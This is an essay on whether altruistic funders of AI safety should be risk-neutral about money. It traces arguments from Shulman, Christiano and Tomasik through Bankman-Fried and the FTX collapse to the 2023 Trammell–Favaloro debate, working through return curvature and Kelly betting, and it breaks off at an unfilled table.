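# Should altruistic funders of AI safety be risk-neutral about money?

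## The early case for taking more risk with money meant for giving, 2012–2015

A donor is risk-neutral about money if she always takes the option with the highest expected payout, however likely it is to pay nothing. Suppose she can give a cause $1 million for certain or take a 10% chance of giving it $15 million. A risk-neutral donor takes the gamble because it pays $1.5 million on average, even though the cause has a 90% chance of getting nothing. In *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, Robert Wiblin (2022) said he would take this gamble, but if the amounts were in billions, he leaned towards the certain $1 billion.

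Members of the effective altruism movement use evidence and calculation to look for the ways of spending money and time that do the most good. One of their causes is AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. Deciding how much financial risk to take is hard in AI safety because the field is small and a few donors supply most of its money, so when the largest donor takes a risk, much of the field's budget depends on the result. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists $409 million of giving in 2025 by Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) and $60 million by the next largest funder. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy is about twenty times as large as the whole field.

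### Risk in money and risk in good done

Moral risk neutrality is different from risk neutrality about money. A morally risk-neutral donor maximises the expected amount of good, and this can make her very careful with money. Suppose $1 million would pay for research that does 100 units of good, and $15 million for research that does only 600, because the best projects are funded first. She would then keep a certain $1 million rather than take a 10% chance of $15 million, which is worth only 60 units on average. *Risk aversion*, a reference page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, draws the same distinction. It describes a person as risk-averse in the "pure" sense if she prefers a safe option even when a risky one offers more, on average, of whatever she values. Risk aversion in the economist's sense comes only from each further dollar adding less value.

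Some philosophers reject moral risk neutrality. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Lara Buchak argues that avoiding risk can be a good reason to divide money between charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one. Writers from 2012 to 2015 mostly didn't address that dispute. They assumed that a donor should maximise expected good, and argued about what this means for her money.

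The answer depends on how fast the marginal value of money, the good done by the next dollar, falls as spending on the cause grows. A standard way to write this down is:

marginal value ∝ (spending)^(−η)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the exponent η (eta) is the curvature. Doubling spending multiplies marginal value by 2^(−η).

| Curvature (η) | Marginal value when spending doubles | Marginal value when spending grows tenfold |
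|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear returns) | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.38 | falls by about 23% | falls by about 58% |
| 1 (logarithmic returns) | falls by 50% | falls by 90% |
| 2 | falls by 75% | falls by 99% |

At η = 1, the total good rises with the logarithm of spending, so raising spending on a cause from $1 billion to $2 billion does as much good as raising it from $2 billion to $4 billion. Economists use the same exponent for a person's own consumption and call it the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Estimates of η for philanthropy came later, and they differ.

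The formula also explains why Wiblin could give different answers when the same choice was posed in billions and in millions of dollars. Under logarithmic returns, a certain $1 billion is better than a 10% chance of $15 billion if everyone else's money for the cause totals less than about $11.5 billion, and worse if it totals more. Wiblin thought $15 billion would multiply the resources of the niche causes he had in mind by between two and five, which implies that everyone else's money totaled between $3.75 billion and $15 billion. The threshold falls within that range, which is consistent with his remark that one could make a theoretical case for either option. For the choice in millions, the threshold is only about $11.5 million, and the fields he would want to fund had far more than that, so the formula favors the gamble.

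### Shulman's argument from start-ups

Carl Shulman made an early version of the case for risk in *Salary or startup?*, published in January 2012 on the site of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. His example is Sam, an invented software engineer at Google who is thinking of leaving to found a company. (This is not Sam Bankman-Fried, who later applied similar reasoning to billions of dollars.) Sam earns about $120,000 a year and gives part of it away.

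Shulman took his evidence from the economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward, who had followed thousands of American start-ups from their first venture capital to the founders' exit (a stock market listing, a sale or a failure). The median time to exit was 49 months. Founding teams made an average of $9.2 million from their shares, but in about two thirds of the firms those shares ended up worth less than $1 million. About half of founders' total gains came from the 2% of firms where the founders' stake passed $100 million.

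A person who wants the money for herself should discount such a payoff heavily, because the first million changes her life far more than the fiftieth. Hall and Woodward measured this discount by calculating certainty equivalents, the guaranteed sums that people with different degrees of risk aversion (η) would value as much as the gamble. The certainty equivalent is the full $9.2 million at η = 0, $2.0 million at η = 1, $0.9 million at η = 2 and $0.6 million at η = 3. Shulman regarded the higher of these η values as standard for personal spending, so the payoff should be worth less than 10% of its average value to an ordinary founder. After also accounting for start-ups that never attract venture capital, he judged founding a company to be about as good as staying at Google.

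Sam's donations are different because the tenth vaccine he buys protects a child about as well as the first, while a tenth pair of shoes does him little good. He can therefore treat a sure gift of $1,000 as roughly equal to a one-in-ten chance of giving $10,000. Shulman suggested that Sam stop giving $10,000 from his salary and instead promise, say, half of whatever he makes above $10 million. Sam's own finances would then carry about the same risk as before, and the people he wants to help would get far more on average, a gain Shulman called a "free lunch".

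The data on the size of the free lunch have two limits. The $9.2 million is for a team, and Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, later put the average at $5.8 million per entrepreneur, with almost three quarters receiving nothing at exit. At η = 2, they found that becoming an entrepreneur was worth barely more than a safe salaried job. So the later work also found the gap between the average and the risk-adjusted value that Shulman's argument depends on.

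The other limit is more serious because the data included only firms that had already raised venture capital. If only one start-up in ten got that far and the rest paid nothing, the average would fall to $0.92 million per team over about four years. Two engineers would earn slightly more than that at Google in the same time, though a start-up would also pay its founders some salary. Shulman reasonably expected someone with Sam's record to be better than most at raising money, but the premium for a donor with an untested idea may be much smaller than in the headline figures.

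He also said that Sam can reason this way only so long as his donations do not "become huge relative to the cause he is working on" and use up its best opportunities. An engineer who gives to global vaccination could hardly donate enough to break this condition, but a founder who sells a company for a billion dollars and cares about a field with a few hundred million dollars a year in funding will break it at once.

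### Donors who gain and lose together

Shulman's argument assumes that the rest of the cause's money stays fixed while Sam takes his risk. Paul Christiano, later a well-known AI alignment researcher, questioned that assumption in *Risk-aversion and investment (for altruists)* (2013). He began with what he called his knee-jerk view that an altruist should be risk-neutral, because her own money is tiny compared with that of all other philanthropists and returns are close to linear over such a small range. He then argued that having a small share of the money is not enough to justify risk neutrality.

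People who are 50% richer tend to give about 50% more, so when markets rise by 10%, a cause should expect about 10% more money, however many donors it has. Most investors also end up holding similar risks. If two investors' holdings earn the same return but don't move in step, both investors would do better to swap half their holdings with each other, since averaging the two reduces the swings without lowering the return. If everyone keeps trading like this, every portfolio comes to follow the market. A small donor who loses 10% in a bad year should then expect the other donors to have lost 10% too, and her remaining money matters more because they have less to give.

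Christiano admitted that his data on giving were thin and that the swapping argument has many loopholes. In an essay on when altruists should be financially risk-averse, Brian Tomasik (2013) added figures from the crash of 2008–2009. Donations to Yale fell by 28% while the market fell by 38%, and individual donations to MIT fell by 32%. Giving fell with the market, but by a little less. Donations to rich universities are an imperfect guide to donations to a young cause like AI safety, which has a handful of backers whose fortunes may rise and fall with a single company.

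A worked example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the funding pool for a cause, meaning all the money available to it from every donor, is equally likely to end up at $20 billion or $2 billion. One donor has $1 million and can swap it for an even chance of $2.2 million or nothing. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so a dollar does ten times as much good in the small pool as in the large one, say 10 units of good rather than 1.

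If she keeps the cash, each dollar is worth 5.5 units on average, so the million is worth 5.5 million units. If she takes the bet and its outcome is unrelated to the size of the pool, she has $1.1 million on average, still at 5.5 units a dollar, which makes 6.05 million units. The bet is then worth 10% more than the cash, as a risk-neutral donor would say. Now suppose the bet wins only when the pool is large. Half the time she adds $2.2 million to a cause that already has $20 billion, at 1 unit a dollar, and the other half she has nothing to give when money is scarce. The bet is now worth 1.1 million units on average, and the cash is worth five times as much. The prize would have to be $11 million for the bet to match the cash.

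The odds, the prize and the donor's small share of the pool are the same in both cases. What changes is the company her money keeps, and how much this matters depends on the curvature. With the value of keeping the cash set at 1, the bet is worth:

| Curvature (η) | Bet independent of the pool | Bet wins only when the pool is large | Bet wins only when the pool is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
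| 0.38 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

With linear returns the correlation makes no difference, but even at η = 0.38 it is enough to turn a good bet into a bad one. The last column shows the case of a donor who looks for assets that pay off when her cause is short of money, one form of what later writers called mission hedging.

### Why Christiano still favoured risky assets

Christiano gave up the argument from smallness but kept most of its conclusion. He now held that how cautious an altruist should be depends on how fast returns diminish for the cause as a whole, and he thought that for most causes they diminish more slowly than logarithmically. He warned against judging this rate from the short run. Someone who has thought of only one good use for $1 million would waste much of a second million if she had to spend it today, but with time to think she could find a use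 nearly as good.

Ordinary investors seem to dislike risk strongly. Christiano estimated that shares return about 3% a year more than safe bonds, which he thought was more than enough to compensate even an investor with logarithmic returns for the risk. He also suspected that other altruists invest as cautiously as everyone else. If so, altruists as a group take too little risk, and a small donor who wants to correct this should put all her money into risky assets, because the other donors already hold the bonds.

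A commenter on Christiano's post, pcm, disputed the risk premium itself, citing Eric Falkenstein's book *Finding Alpha* as evidence that low-risk shares do better than high-risk ones and that private equity does no better than listed companies. Tomasik conceded a similar point about shares that are more volatile than the market. The objection doesn't deny that shares return more than bonds, though pcm doubted that risk explains the difference. It does give a reason to doubt that a donor who moves from ordinary shares into more volatile ones will earn a higher return.

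Start-ups fared better than the stock market in Christiano's analysis. A founder cannot sell off most of the risk in her company, because buyers would worry that she would stop working hard once she had less at stake. She is left with a large idiosyncratic risk, meaning one that is specific to her venture and only weakly correlated with other donors' wealth. Most people want a high expected return for bearing such a risk, but an altruist who gives to a large cause doesn't need one. Shulman's advice to Sam therefore survives the objection about correlated wealth, at least to the extent that his company's success is independent of other donors' wealth.

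How much a donor should stake also depends on her share of the pool. The Kelly criterion is a betting rule that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and a bettor who follows it never stakes everything on a bet that can be lost. In the independent bet above, which has an even chance of returning 2.2 times the stake or nothing, a donor who supplies the entire pool and faces logarithmic returns should stake about 8% of her money, while one who supplies a thousandth of the pool should stake all of hers. Christiano thought that investors in a rare cause should probably follow something like the Kelly rule, while those in a popular one should use their own holdings to bring the cause's combined holdings closer to it.

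Christiano made a related exception for donors who hold the same assets. If many of a cause's backers concentrate on one investment, their wealth rises and falls together, so as a group they should diversify. His example was a vegetarian movement whose supporters would all go broke if McDonald's folded. AI safety, with its few large donors, is much closer to these exceptions than to the popular causes for which he recommended going all in.

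### Large charities, new ones and the billionth dollar

Tomasik fully accepted moral risk neutrality, holding that sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one. He agreed with Christiano that giving is highly correlated with overall wealth, but doubted that this matters much, because the value of an extra dollar should fall much more slowly for a charity as it gets richer than for a person. In his example, a charity prevents 1 unit of suffering per dollar up to $100 million and 0.9 units per dollar beyond that. A crash that cuts its income from $110 million to $90 million raises the value of its next dollar by only about 11%, compared with the tenfold difference between the two pools above. He concluded that altruists should be much closer to risk-neutral than most investors.

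Tomasik focused mainly on the kind of organisation that gets the money. A big charity that can grow, such as Oxfam, has diminishing returns because it hires the best staff and funds the best projects first, but the decline is slow enough for most donors to ignore. A new charity needs seed money to exist at all. It cannot grow quickly even if someone gives it millions, and its fifth employee may be much less suited to the work than its first. If such a charity depends on a few funders, he argued, they should be risk-averse, because a steady income is worth more to it than the chance of a windfall. This matters less if the charity has many possible funders, because one or two of them will probably do well.

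The same thinking applies to donors who plan their careers together. Suppose two altruists are each about to join a start-up with a 3% chance of paying them $10 million. If they join the same one, they have a 3% chance of earning $20 million between them. If they join different ones whose chances of success are independent, the expected total is the same, but they have an almost 6% chance of earning at least $10 million. If the first $10 million does most of the good, they should join different start-ups.

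Not everyone agreed that small organisations run out of good uses for money so soon. Todd (2016), *6 common mistakes in the effective altruism community*, lists assuming diminishing returns for small charities as one of the mistakes. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Diminishing returns* cites an argument by Michael Dickens, also from 2016, that work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival, including AI) showed no detectable diminishing returns. Even if that was true of the sums available at the time, it may be weak evidence about the returns on sums as large as a billionaire could give.

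Tomasik imagined having $1 billion to give. It had taken him years to find a few charities with budgets of around $1 million that he thought exceptional, and he doubted he could find hundreds in a lifetime. He could hire staff to look for him, but they would choose somewhat differently, applicants would make their projects look more appealing to his foundation, and many of the best projects would have found money elsewhere. He guessed that $1 billion would be worth at most 300 to 500 times as much as $1 million.

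The value of η implied by Tomasik's guess depends on how much other donors give. For a donor alone in her field, a ratio between 300 and 500 implies an η of 0.10 to 0.17, which makes value close to linear in money. If other donors already supply $1 billion, a ratio of 500 implies an η of 2. A risk-neutral donor would give up a certain $1 million for anything better than a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 billion. On Tomasik's figures, a donor in either situation should require odds of at least 1 in 500, and perhaps 1 in 300.

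## Bankman-Fried's near-neutral position and the fall of FTX, 2020–2022

Sam Bankman-Fried studied physics at MIT, worked at the trading firm Jane Street to earn money to give away, and then founded a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research. In 2019 he started FTX, an exchange where other people could trade cryptocurrencies. He told 80,000 Hours (2022) that he had given FTX a 20% chance of any success, and that nobody else at the company was as optimistic. He went ahead because 20% of a very large sum was still a large sum, which is how Shulman had told his hypothetical engineer to reason. By early 2022 he was worth around $20 billion, about twenty times the $1 billion Tomasik had imagined. He planned to give almost all of it away, partly to longtermist causes (those meant to protect the distant future, including AI safety).

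### A one-in-ten bet and a trillion dollars

Bankman-Fried explained his attitude to risk in a Twitter thread in December 2020, quoted in Elm Wealth's *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle* (2022). He imagined someone with $100,000 who can bet any part of it. The bet wins 10% of the time and pays 10,000 times the stake. For a simple bet like this, the Kelly criterion gives

share of wealth to stake = p − (1 − p)/b

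where p is the chance of winning and b is the profit on each dollar staked. Here that is 0.1 − 0.9/10,000, or almost exactly 10%, so a Kelly bettor stakes about $10,000. Bankman-Fried thought $10,000 was reasonable in many cases, but said he would stake more like $50,000 because his own utility function was "closer to linear" than logarithmic.

| Stake | Wealth after losing | Wealth after winning | Expected wealth | Long-run growth per bet, staking the same share each time |
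|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $90,000 | $100 million | $10 million | 81% |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $500 million | $50 million | 26% |
| $100,000 | nothing | $1 billion | $100 million | ruin |

A Kelly bettor chooses the stake with the highest figure in the last column, and a risk-neutral bettor chooses the one with the highest expected wealth. Bankman-Fried's $50,000 lies between the two. It is five times the Kelly stake, but someone who repeatedly staked half her wealth on this bet would still get richer in the long run. She would get poorer only if she staked more than about 62% each time.

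Bankman-Fried justified the larger stake by the size of the pool, using $1 trillion as the figure for everyone else's money. Christiano had begun with the same argument, that even logarithmic returns are close to linear for one person's fortune when it is small relative to the pool.

He didn't need the trillion for a bet of this size. A donor with logarithmic returns should stake about 10% of the whole pool, including her own money, so she should stake all $100,000 if everyone else together has at least $900,000. A stake of $50,000 would be right only if everyone else had $400,000, so his answer was more cautious than his argument implied.

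The trillion makes a large difference to someone with $20 billion. Suppose he can stake any part of it on a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the stake and a 49% chance of losing it. The Kelly stake is 2% of the pool.

| Money from everyone else | Kelly stake | Share of his $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | all of it |
| $40 billion | $1.2 billion | 6% |
| $2 billion | $0.44 billion | 2% |

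The middle row roughly fits the effective altruism movement before the crash, when by one commenter's estimate it had about $60 billion, including Bankman-Fried's money. The last row is closer to AI safety. In November 2022 Wiblin recalled that $200 billion was on the order of 100 times everything spent so far on targeted AI alignment work, which implies spending of about $2 billion.

A trillion dollars is a sensible pool for a donor who would be equally happy to fund anything. Bankman-Fried told 80,000 Hours that governments spend tens of trillions of dollars a year and that fighting a single tropical disease can take a billion a year. But health ministries wouldn't replace a lost AI safety budget, so a donor to AI safety shouldn't count their money in her pool. She could move to global health once the best AI safety projects had funding, which would stop the value of each extra dollar from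 falling indefinitely. That supports near-neutrality only if she thinks global health does nearly as much good per dollar as those AI safety projects.

### Where he allowed for diminishing returns

Bankman-Fried estimated that donors could spend $100 billion or more before running out of good uses for the money. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that effective altruists would have to invent new ways to spend money to use all they were going to have. He expected them to succeed, and said he could already see how to spend billions a year extremely well.

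The $100 billion figure is weak evidence about how quickly returns diminish. Under logarithmic returns, a cause's hundredth billion can still be put to good use even though it does a hundredth as much good as the first. Near-neutrality requires later billions to do almost as much good as earlier ones, and Bankman-Fried offered little evidence that they would in AI safety.

Bankman-Fried was less guarded in a talk to students at Stanford, transcribed in *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism*. He said that "this stuff is linear" and that there was no special virtue in having at least some impact. He thought anyone earning money to give who had more than a 30% chance of reaching their target was almost certainly not ambitious enough, and should probably be on a path where the median amount they give is close to zero. By Shulman and Christiano's arguments, this is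 good advice for one student whose success is independent of other donors' wealth, but Bankman-Fried was applying much the same advice to a fortune larger than the rest of the field's money.

### Betting the Earth

Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, and Bankman-Fried said yes, very strongly. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance that everything disappears, played repeatedly, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried first checked that the two Earths couldn't interact, since people from the first might otherwise have settled the second anyway, and then accepted the hypothetical. When Cowen objected that repeated play would leave nothing, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

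Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by 22%. The chance that any Earths are left after ten rounds is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 840, and in that case there are 1,024. Someone betting money at the same odds could stake 2% of it each time, as Kelly recommends. Her expected gain over ten rounds would be only 0.4%, but she couldn't lose more than 18%.

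Cowen's question tests moral risk neutrality, because the prize is welfare itself. Someone who would accept his bet with Earths at stake can still consistently refuse to bet a charitable fortune on the same terms.

A common argument against such bets is that Kelly bettors win in the long run. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979, reprinted 2011), the economist Paul Samuelson granted that over enough bets the Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone who follows her own taste for risk. But he denied that this makes Kelly the right rule for everyone. His argument in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011) covers people whose utility is proportional to wealth raised to a power γ, divided by γ. Unless γ is 0, the logarithmic case, another rule is better for them than Kelly over any number of bets, and Kelly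 never becomes a good approximation to the best rule. A person with linear utility (γ = 1) who switched to Kelly would give up the 1-in-840 outcome that supplies all her expected wealth.

In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (2016), the finance scholar William Ziemba conceded that the Kelly criterion maximises only logarithmic utility, but defended it as a practical rule. He also showed that it involves substantial risk. In 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14%, Kelly bettors turned $1,000 into more than $100,000 in 166 runs, but finished with only $18 in the worst run. Bettors who staked half as much exceeded $100,000 in one run.

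More recent mathematics supports Paul Samuelson. In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026) prove that over a long horizon the choices of someone maximising expected utility generally depend on outcomes that almost never happen. An investor with little aversion to risk plans for an improbably lucky run and will almost surely be disappointed. They don't say whether she is wrong to plan this way. Paul Samuelson's result shows what follows for a donor if the good her money does is linear in the amount, but not that anyone ought to have linear utility. For a donor with $20 billion and an interest in AI safety, the assumption of linearity was doubtful.

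### The collapse and its cost to grantees

In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2022, Bankman-Fried put the chance that he would end up giving less than $1 billion at under 10%. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November that year, according to 80,000 Hours' later note on the episode. Alameda had lost heavily, and Fortune (2023) reported the allegation that Bankman-Fried had told it to cover the shortfall in its balance sheet with FTX customers' deposits. He received a 25-year prison sentence for the fraud, according to Fortune (2024).

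Bankman-Fried gave to longtermist causes mainly through the FTX Future Fund, and he had told 80,000 Hours that his foundation aimed to give more than $100 million in 2022. The fund's staff resigned as FTX collapsed. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their resignation statement that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed, but they did not give a total.

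Grantees who had already been paid could also lose the money, because the bankruptcy estate sought to recover payments for FTX's creditors. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid the estate $26,786,503. According to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, this equalled everything it had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. It used either the FTX money itself or money from other donors who supported the settlement, so donors unconnected to FTX may have borne some of the cost.

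In October 2023 the estate also asked the court for a subpoena to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, saying that FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to it in 2022, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). In the filing quoted in PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023), the estate said that the Center had refused to account for the money voluntarily. An organisation that hires staff with a grant and then has to repay it can be worse off than if it had never applied.

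The damage to the movement's reputation is harder to measure, but its ties to Bankman-Fried were close. Fortune (2022) reported that the Future Fund had given $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview, a philanthropic adviser that listed the fund's chief executive among its advisers. 80,000 Hours had presented Bankman-Fried as a model of an ambitious, high-impact career, and had to add a notice withdrawing the endorsement. The coin-flip thought experiment also became part of the public case against him. At his sentencing in March 2024, Judge Kaplan called him a man willing to flip a coin on the continued existence of life on Earth (quoted in Cowen 2024, *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*).

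### Wiblin's correction

Wiblin's April 2022 description of the 80,000 Hours episode told readers to take the 10% chance of $15 billion over the certain $1 billion because its expected value was higher, and called this "totally rational". After the collapse, the journalist Matt Yglesias criticised the passage, and Wiblin withdrew it in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*. He said he had meant to endorse expected value in general and had never believed in risk neutrality about very large sums. Such neutrality would contradict 80,000 Hours' own framework for comparing problems, which implies logarithmic returns if one holds a problem's tractability constant.

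Under the curvature formula, if one donor supplies all of a cause's money, total good is proportional to spending raised to the power 1 − η (for η below 1). His gamble is then better than the certain payout if 0.1 × 15^(1−η) is greater than 1, which requires η to be below about 0.15. The gamble becomes more attractive as other donors give more.

| Curvature (η) | The gamble wins if other donors supply more than |
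|---|---|
| 0 | nothing (it always wins) |
| 0.38 | $2.4 billion |
| 1 | $11.5 billion |
| 2 | $27 billion |

If other donors supply $2 billion, as the alignment figure suggests, the certain billion is slightly better than the gamble even at η = 0.38. Under logarithmic returns, it does almost twice as much good.

These calculations assume that a donor who loses has nothing to give. Wiblin thought the real risk was worse, because people build organisations and careers around the funding they expect from a foundation, and a donor who stakes the whole endowment may leave them unable to finish their work. He wrote that gambling with all of one's existing funds can mean "going far below zero in impact". He also repeated Christiano's warning about donors whose wealth falls at the same time.

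Even modest harm is enough to change the answer. With linear returns, the gamble beats the certain $1 billion by $500 million on average. But it loses 90% of the time, so the advantage would disappear if each loss did harm that took $560 million of good grants to offset. Less harm, relative to the stake, is enough to cancel a smaller edge. Staking $20 billion on the 51% bet gains $400 million on average, and harm worth about $820 million in the losing case, only 4% of the stake, would cancel that gain.

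### Yagudin's case for the gamble

Misha Yagudin replied under Wiblin's post that showing some degree of risk aversion was trivial, and that Wiblin should have looked at actual curves of returns. He said he would probably take the 10% chance of $15 billion. He argued that refusing it implies that marginal cost-effectiveness would fall at least threefold, very roughly, as a donor added $15 billion.

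Yagudin's threshold is about right if marginal value falls in a straight line. The gamble pays $1.5 billion on average, so it loses only if the average dollar of the $15 billion does less than two thirds as much good as the average dollar of the first billion. For that to happen with a straight-line decline, marginal value must fall slightly more than threefold. With logarithmic returns, it falls faster at the start, so a 2.3-fold drop is enough. Wiblin guessed that the last grant from such a pot would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as the first, so he and Yagudin disagreed over a fairly narrow range.

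Yagudin had some evidence for global health, where Open Philanthropy's standard for grants hadn't changed drastically after its funds changed substantially. He admitted that longtermism was harder. Many grants that passed the current bar seemed mediocre to him, so large future investments might well beat them. He suggested buying a big stake in the chipmaker TSMC, or helping a company like Anthropic match its rivals' research spending, though he wasn't sure the latter would be good.

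Wiblin answered that a controlling stake in TSMC would tie up more than $200 billion. For this to be as good a use of money as current spending on existential risk, the stake would have to be very valuable or the current spending very ineffective. But he accepted that there was a plausible case for either choice. The size of the pool also matters. Under logarithmic returns, the gamble wins by about 15% if the pool is the movement's remaining money, which Yagudin put at about $20 billion, but loses badly if it is AI safety's $2 billion. A donor who regards global health as a good substitute for AI safety can use the larger figure.

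### Whether FTX is evidence against risk neutrality

Bankman-Fried lost money that belonged to his customers, so it is hard to draw a lesson from his case about donors who gamble with their own. Elm Wealth considered only his stated preferences about his own wealth, and argued that anyone who acts on them will almost surely go bust. Repeatedly buying fairly priced options on the stock market would be enough to ruin such a person, even without a crypto exchange.

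*SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism* connects effective altruism more strongly to FTX's fall, attributing much of what happened to Bankman-Fried's philosophy of risk and part of that philosophy to effective altruist ideas. It identifies FTX's loan of customer funds to Alameda as the trigger, but says Alameda's position might have brought down both firms even without the loan, with less harm to depositors. The essay still considers the basic argument for taking risks fairly sound. A former Alameda employee, commenting under Beckstead and colleagues' statement, didn't think Bankman-Fried's character flaws came from effective altruism.

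A single loss is weak evidence against risk neutrality, since a risk-neutral donor expects to lose most of the time. Risk neutrality also doesn't justify fraud, because an altruist has to count customers' losses as well as the gains of the people she hopes to help, and this makes a bet with stolen deposits look much worse. FTX is better evidence against the assumption, made in most of the examples, that the worst possible result is zero. Another commenter under the statement made this point, citing the people Bankman-Fried had failed to pay and the harm to effective altruism.

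That leaves room for a qualified defence of his reasoning for much smaller donors. Someone can reject risk neutrality for the largest donors, especially in AI safety, where the second $100 million of research probably buys much less than the first, and still think it reasonable for a small donor to stake her whole giving budget on a 51% double-or-nothing bet. Under logarithmic returns, the Kelly formula puts the cut-off at 2% of the pool, or $40 million in a pool of $2 billion. A donor with less than that can stake everything, provided that other donors aren't making the same bet and nobody is depending on the money.

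## The dispute after FTX over how fast returns diminish, 2023

After FTX collapsed, many people who wrote about giving accepted that a very large donor should be careful with money, but most of them still thought donors should take much more investment risk than people saving for themselves. The economist Philip Trammell challenged that view in *Against much financial risk tolerance* (2023). His best guess, with wide uncertainty, was that donors in effective altruism should take about as much financial risk as the average foundation. By his rough reading, foundations keep about 70% of their money in shares, 10% in cash and bonds, and 20% in other investments. That is only slightly riskier than the usual rule of thumb for savers, 60% in shares and 40% in bonds.

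Trammell assumed moral risk neutrality, so he disagreed with Shulman, Christiano and Tomasik only about how the marginal value of money changes. He saw little reason to assume that η is lower for a good cause than for a typical household, for which most published estimates are well above 1. Replying in a personal capacity, Peter Favaloro of Open Philanthropy doubted that returns to giving diminish faster than logarithmically.

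### An estimate from global health

Favaloro and Berger (2021) had published the best-documented figure. *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause prioritization framework* put η at 0.375 for the programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends, many of which prevent deaths from malaria and other diseases in poor countries. GiveWell had projected how much money it could place at different levels of cost-effectiveness, and Open Philanthropy fitted a curve with a constant η to those projections.

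In 2020 GiveWell found about $210 million of opportunities at least ten times as cost-effective as giving cash to poor households. The fitted curve implies that it could have placed about $380 million by lowering that standard to eight times. The following year it expected to find roughly $400 million at the lower standard, according to Open Philanthropy. The closeness of the two figures is mildly encouraging, but GiveWell was quite uncertain about its projections and wouldn't have wanted to defend them independently.

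Even with this fairly flat curve, a donor who supplies a field's whole budget should bet all of it double-or-nothing only if her chance of winning is above about 65%, whereas a risk-neutral donor would accept anything above 50%. Demaree (2022), in *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong*, was willing to stake GiveWell's annual budget at a 60% chance of winning, which makes sense only if returns diminish even more slowly or other funding would replace the lost money.

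Trammell's main objection was that the estimate assumes other donors, health ministries and poor families have as much money as before when spending on GiveWell's programmes rises. But an investor needs to know how much more valuable her money becomes when markets fall, and in a deep slump all of these groups may have less. Poor families may then feed their children worse, which makes the children more likely to die of malaria. Trammell therefore thought 0.375 was probably much too low for investment decisions, and cited a very rough estimate by Michael Dickens that put the figure at 1 or more, perhaps above 3.

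Suppose a crash halves spending on GiveWell's programmes. On the fitted curve, the next dollar then does 30% more good than before. For the effective η to be 1, it would have to do twice as much good as before, so losses elsewhere would have to raise its value by a further 54%. If the value of aid is inversely proportional to the recipients' other resources, those resources would have to shrink by about 35%.

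Favaloro thought it very unlikely that the correction could be that big. Government budgets in poor countries, foreign aid and subsistence farming don't follow the stock market closely from year to year, and subsistence farming supplies about half of the calories in rural Africa. He accepted that the link is probably stronger over decades, but said that only a small part of today's money will stay unspent that long. An endowment that earns 7% a year and spends 7% a year will have spent three quarters of its original money after 20 years, while the remaining quarter will have grown back to the original total. On that reckoning, Trammell's advice should apply to perhaps a quarter of the endowment. Open Philanthropy's main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, also planned to spend everything within their lifetimes.

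Trammell conceded that the long-run link might be weak enough to justify an effective η below 1, so Favaloro had the stronger argument for global health, at least over short periods. His answer helps much less with AI safety, where the other money comes largely from people with fortunes in technology companies rather than from farms and health ministries.

### Why adding causes together flattens the curve

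Favaloro also argued that η for a whole cause can be much lower than η for any one part of it. Suppose giving cash to any single household has logarithmic returns, but some households are poorer or easier to reach than others. A charity starts with those households. As its budget grows, it gives them more and also adds new households, so the value of its next dollar falls more slowly than if it had kept giving to the same people. The same happens again when a donor spreads money across several causes.

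Trammell had worked out a version of this himself. In his example, causes are ordered by existing funding, and each has slightly more than the last, by a constant amount. A donor tops up the poorest causes to a common level. Raising that level brings in more causes, so doubling it takes four times as much money. If η is 1 within each cause, doubling the level halves the value of the next dollar. Quadrupling her budget therefore halves that value, which makes her overall η 0.5.

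The flattening depends on the causes starting from different levels. If every household is equally poor and equally easy to reach, no household is a better place to start, and η stays the same however many the donor helps. Trammell thought the effect could cut η by more than half under vaguely reasonable assumptions. He told Favaloro that it could change the conclusion on its own, but he wasn't sure it outweighed the arguments for caution.

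A donor willing to fund malaria nets, farm animal welfare and AI safety gets the full benefit of this effect, while one who will fund only AI safety has to rely on the variety within that field.

### From curvature to a portfolio

Writers on this question often turned η into investment advice with a formula from the economist Robert Merton:

share of wealth in stocks = (μ − r)/(ησ²)

Here μ is the expected return on stocks, r is the return on safe bonds and σ is the volatility of stocks. Trammell used 6%, 1% and 14%.

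| Curvature (η) | Share of wealth in stocks | Sudden fall in stocks that would wipe out the investor |
|---|---|---|
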